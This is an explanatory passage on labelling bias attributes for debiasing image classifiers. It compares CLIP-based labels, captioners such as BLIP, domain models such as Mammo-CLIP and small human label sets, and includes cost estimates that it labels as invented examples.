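### Attributes that nobody writes down

Udandarao and colleagues also counted mismatched pairs, in which the image and caption shared no concept. The share was 5.3% in LAION-400M, which had already been filtered with CLIP. It was 14 to 17% in three of the other datasets and 36.5% in YFCC-15M.

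For bias attributes, even these figures are too favourable. If a photograph shows a duck on a lake and the caption mentions only the duck, the pair counts as matched, although it can't teach a model anything about the word "lake". The number of useful pairs for an attribute $a$ is

$$n_a=N\,v_a\,m_a$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $v_a$ is the share of images in which the attribute is visible, and $m_a$ is the share of those images whose text mentions it. The next table applies this to the 222,628 MIMIC-CXR studies behind CXR-CLIP. All the percentages are invented.

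| | Visible | Mentioned when visible | Useful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (the class) | 4% | 95% | 8,460 |
| Chest tube | 5% | 80% | 8,905 |
| Metal token | 50% | 0.01% | 11 |

In this example, the metal token is by far the most common of the three in the images, and a classifier would easily learn it. But it has only about 1/800 as many useful pairs as the tube. At the invented rate of 10 points per factor of ten, a vision-language model would be 29 points less accurate on the token than on the tube.

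Web captions, like radiology reports, record what mattered to the writer. Li and colleagues, who developed BLIP, give the example of a web photograph that the photographer captioned "from bridge near my house", without mentioning the birds or the water in it. BLIP generated the caption "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset" for the same photograph.

Journal articles leave things out too. Zhang and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to match 980 hospital images with similar figures from PubMed Central, then compared the conditions mentioned in the texts. These matches missed more cases of enlarged heart than matches found with ordinary CLIP. They think this is probably because figure captions list conditions less fully than clinical reports do. Biomedical captions are also often too long for CLIP, whose text network takes at most 76 tokens (words or parts of words). BiomedCLIP has a higher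 limit.

Pretraining text sometimes describes the shortcut better than the class. Mammo-CLIP's screening reports describe calcifications, the bias attribute in the RSNA test, but don't explicitly mention cancer, the class. An important attribute may be missing from the text, so it is safer to search a sample of the reports for the relevant words than to assume they appear.

### Getting more out of few pairs

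BLIP's training shows one way to deal with missing descriptions. Li and colleagues first trained a model on the original pairs, then trained two copies of it on human captions from MS-COCO, one as a captioner and the other as a filter. The captioner wrote a new caption for every web image, the filter discarded old and new captions that didn't match their images, and a new BLIP model was trained on what was left. In a test on Flickr photographs without further training, BLIP trained on the 14 million images ranked a correct caption first for 94.8% of photographs with this method, compared with 93.9% without it.

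Varied captions worked better than predictable ones, even though the filter rejected more of them (25% versus 19%). Li and colleagues suggest that the most probable captions tend to be safe phrases already common in the data.

A captioner can add a lake that a photographer forgot to mention, because it was trained on captioned images of other lakes. It would help little with a metal token on an X-ray if no caption in its training set describes one. A hospital that wanted a captioner for such details would need experts to describe some of them first.

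Mammo-CLIP gets more training pairs from each patient by matching both standard views of the breast with both main sections of the report, along with altered versions of each. CXR-CLIP uses a similar technique. The technique makes better use of the existing text but can't add an attribute that isn't in the text.

### Small sets of human labels

Using CLIP's labels takes much less work than labelling every image by hand, but Ghosal and Li's experiments suggest that a small fraction of the human labels does about as well. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when people label only part of the validation set and a trained predictor labels the training images. SSA is the earlier method by Nam and colleagues.

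| Source of the labels | Waterbirds images labelled | Waterbirds accuracy | CelebA images labelled | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, PG-DRO | None listed | 89.4 ± 0.6 | None listed | 88.8 ± 0.9 |
| People (5%), PG-DRO | About 60 | 89.2 ± 0.5 | 988 | 89.4 ± 1.0 |
| People (10%), PG-DRO | About 120 | 90.3 | About 1,990 | 90.6 |
| People (5%), SSA | About 60 | 87.1 ± 0.7 | About 990 | 86.7 ± 1.1 |
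| People (10%), SSA | About 120 | 88.9 | About 1,990 | 90.0 |

PG-DRO scored 0.2 points higher with CLIP's labels than with the 5% set on Waterbirds, and 0.6 points lower on CelebA. Both differences are smaller than one standard error, so these results give no reason to prefer either source. The CLIP version may not have used fewer human labels, since it is unclear whether Ghosal and Li chose its settings using the validation set's recorded group labels.

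The figure of 60 images is somewhat low for a new dataset, because the Waterbirds validation set contains many more minority images than the training set. Nam and colleagues took a tenth of the validation set and trained their predictor on half of that, and those 58 images included six waterbirds on land. A random sample of 60 training images would contain 0.7 on average, and about half of such samples would contain none.

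An annotator can reduce this problem by using the existing class labels. About one waterbird in twenty is on land, so 120 waterbirds should include about six on land. Another 120 landbirds should include about six on water. That makes 240 images instead of 60, which is still only 5% of the training set.

Nam and colleagues tested SSA with a 5% sample of CelebA's skewed validation set. The sample had only eight blond men, four of whom were used to train the predictor. SSA scored about three points lower than with the full validation set, but still far above ordinary training. A small random sample can therefore be enough if it contains at least a few images from each group.

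Human labels can help much more in a rare domain. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether Mammo-CLIP could find calcifications in VinDr's mammograms from a pair of prompts, one for calcification and one for its absence. The version trained only on the Pittsburgh reports had an AUC of 0.61. A linear classifier on the same image vectors reached 0.91 after training on labels for 10% of VinDr's training images, fewer than 2,000. For masses, the AUC was 0.48 with prompts and 0.73 with the classifier.

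The reports were still useful, because the image network had learned from them which features to detect. When Ghosh and colleagues trained CLIP's ResNet-50 on the same reports, with images reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, a linear classifier using all of VinDr's training labels reached only 0.55. So in mammography the best use of a specialised model may be to get better results from a small set of human labels, as SpurCon did with 40 examples.

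### What each route costs

Papers on debiasing seldom give the price of a label. Ghosal and Li timed their computers but not their annotators, and Nam and colleagues only presume that bias labels cost more than class labels. A rough estimate is still possible. If an annotator needs five seconds to judge a background or a face (an assumption), the work takes this long:

| Dataset | 5% of the validation set | All training and validation images |
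|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 images, 5 minutes | 5,994 images, 8.3 hours |
| CelebA | 988 images, 1.4 hours | 182,637 images, 254 hours |

CLIP labelled each of these datasets in well under an hour. This saves weeks of work compared with fully annotating CelebA, but at most an hour or two of a person's time compared with labelling the small set, although the small set also requires training a predictor. A careful user would probably label some images by hand anyway, to check CLIP's accuracy in the minority groups.

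The calculation for CLIP leaves out the cost of building it, and rightly so. OpenAI has already paid for the training and anyone can download the model, so a new user pays only for writing prompts and running it. The same is true of BiomedCLIP, CXR-CLIP and Mammo-CLIP, which are also public. For a field that has no such model, the full cost of building one counts. Suppose that this costs $F$, that one expert label costs $c$, and that each bias attribute would take $m$ labels by hand or $k$ labels to check the new model. Building the model is cheaper than hand labelling once the number of attributes $K$ satisfies

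$$K\,(m-k)\,c>F$$

In an invented example, the model costs \$300,000, each label costs \$3, and each attribute needs 1,000 hand labels without the model or 100 to check the model's output. The model would pay for itself after about 111 attributes, and a hospital is unlikely to suspect that many shortcuts. If each attribute instead needed 100,000 hand labels, one or two attributes would be enough. The case for building a model to save labels therefore rests on comparing it with full annotation, which the small-label results suggest is often unnecessary.

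The number of checking labels, $k$, may also be higher than 100 in a rare domain. If prompts work as poorly as they did for calcifications, the user needs nearly as many labels with the model as without it. A hospital could still have good reason to build such a model, for example for diagnosis or searching its archive, and using it to label for bias would then add little cost.

Computing is probably the smaller part of $F$. CXR-CLIP (You et al.) was trained on four graphics processors, whereas BLIP took 32. Getting the text is harder. Radiologists write reports as part of their job, so a hospital already has them, although it may not be allowed to share them. Most satellite images have no such reports. If somebody had to write a description of each image just to train a labeller, it would be quicker to record the bias attribute directly.

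Further training on too little text can also make a model worse. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on a small set of radiology images and captions. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on figures from across the biomedical literature, it found the right caption less often than ordinary CLIP did. They think the further training may have erased some of what CLIP had learned.

For common attributes such as backgrounds or gender, CLIP is the cheapest place to start, with a few dozen to a few hundred human labels as a check. In a field with its own vision-language model, the reports it was trained on may not mention the attribute, so it makes sense to test the prompts on a small labelled sample first. If the prompts fail, the user can train a predictor on that sample instead. Without a suitable model, hand labels are likely to be cheaper unless the user needs labels for very many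 images or attributes.

### Paying to find the bias

All these estimates assume that somebody has already identified the bias. Finding it is separate work, and that work is the same whether a person or CLIP then labels the images. Ghosh and colleagues spent about \$28 on the language model in LADDER, a small sum compared with the cost of the clinicians' time needed to review its hypotheses. They warn that the method may not suit fields with little text, where CLIP's labels are also least reliable.

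If the first guess about the bias is wrong, relabeling with CLIP takes only a new pair of prompts, while an annotator has to go through the sample again. But an annotator can also notice other patterns in the pictures. Someone sorting 240 bird photographs by background may notice that many of the waterbird pictures come from the same photographer and carry the same watermark, while CLIP would return only "land" or "water" for each one.
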